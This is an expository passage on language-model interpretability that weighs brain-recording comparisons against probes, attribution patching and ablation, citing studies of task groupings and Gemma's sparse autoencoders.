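A weakness of direct methods is that researchers have to decide what to look for. A probe needs labels, and attribution patching needs a task with a right and a wrong answer. If a model has an important feature that nobody has thought of, researchers won't look for it with either method. Brain recordings don't need labels, which is why Toneva and Wehbe proposed using them. If a feature without an obvious name predicts activity in a well-understood brain region, that region's function suggests what to test.

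Neuroscience has already supplied some useful hypotheses. Han and colleagues chose their four kinds of task because different brain networks support them. When they grouped the tasks only by which model neurons the tasks shared, they recovered nearly the same four groups. The older, much smaller GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else. This suggests that the grouping depends on what a model can do and isn't just a product of how the researchers wrote the tasks. The hypothesis came from decades of brain research, but Han and colleagues could test it without comparing any model's activations with brain recordings.

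Ablation could also show whether brain fit is a good reason to prefer one of Gemma's two SAEs to the other. Researchers could remove entries from each and compare how specific the effects on Gemma's output are. If the SAE that fits the brain better usually had more specific effects, across many models and SAEs, brain fit would be a useful guide to features that are hard to test directly. Otherwise, there would be little reason to prefer that SAE for studying the model.

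The case for brain recordings would be much stronger if someone used them to find a feature that direct methods had missed and then showed by ablation that the model uses it. None of these studies reports such a feature.
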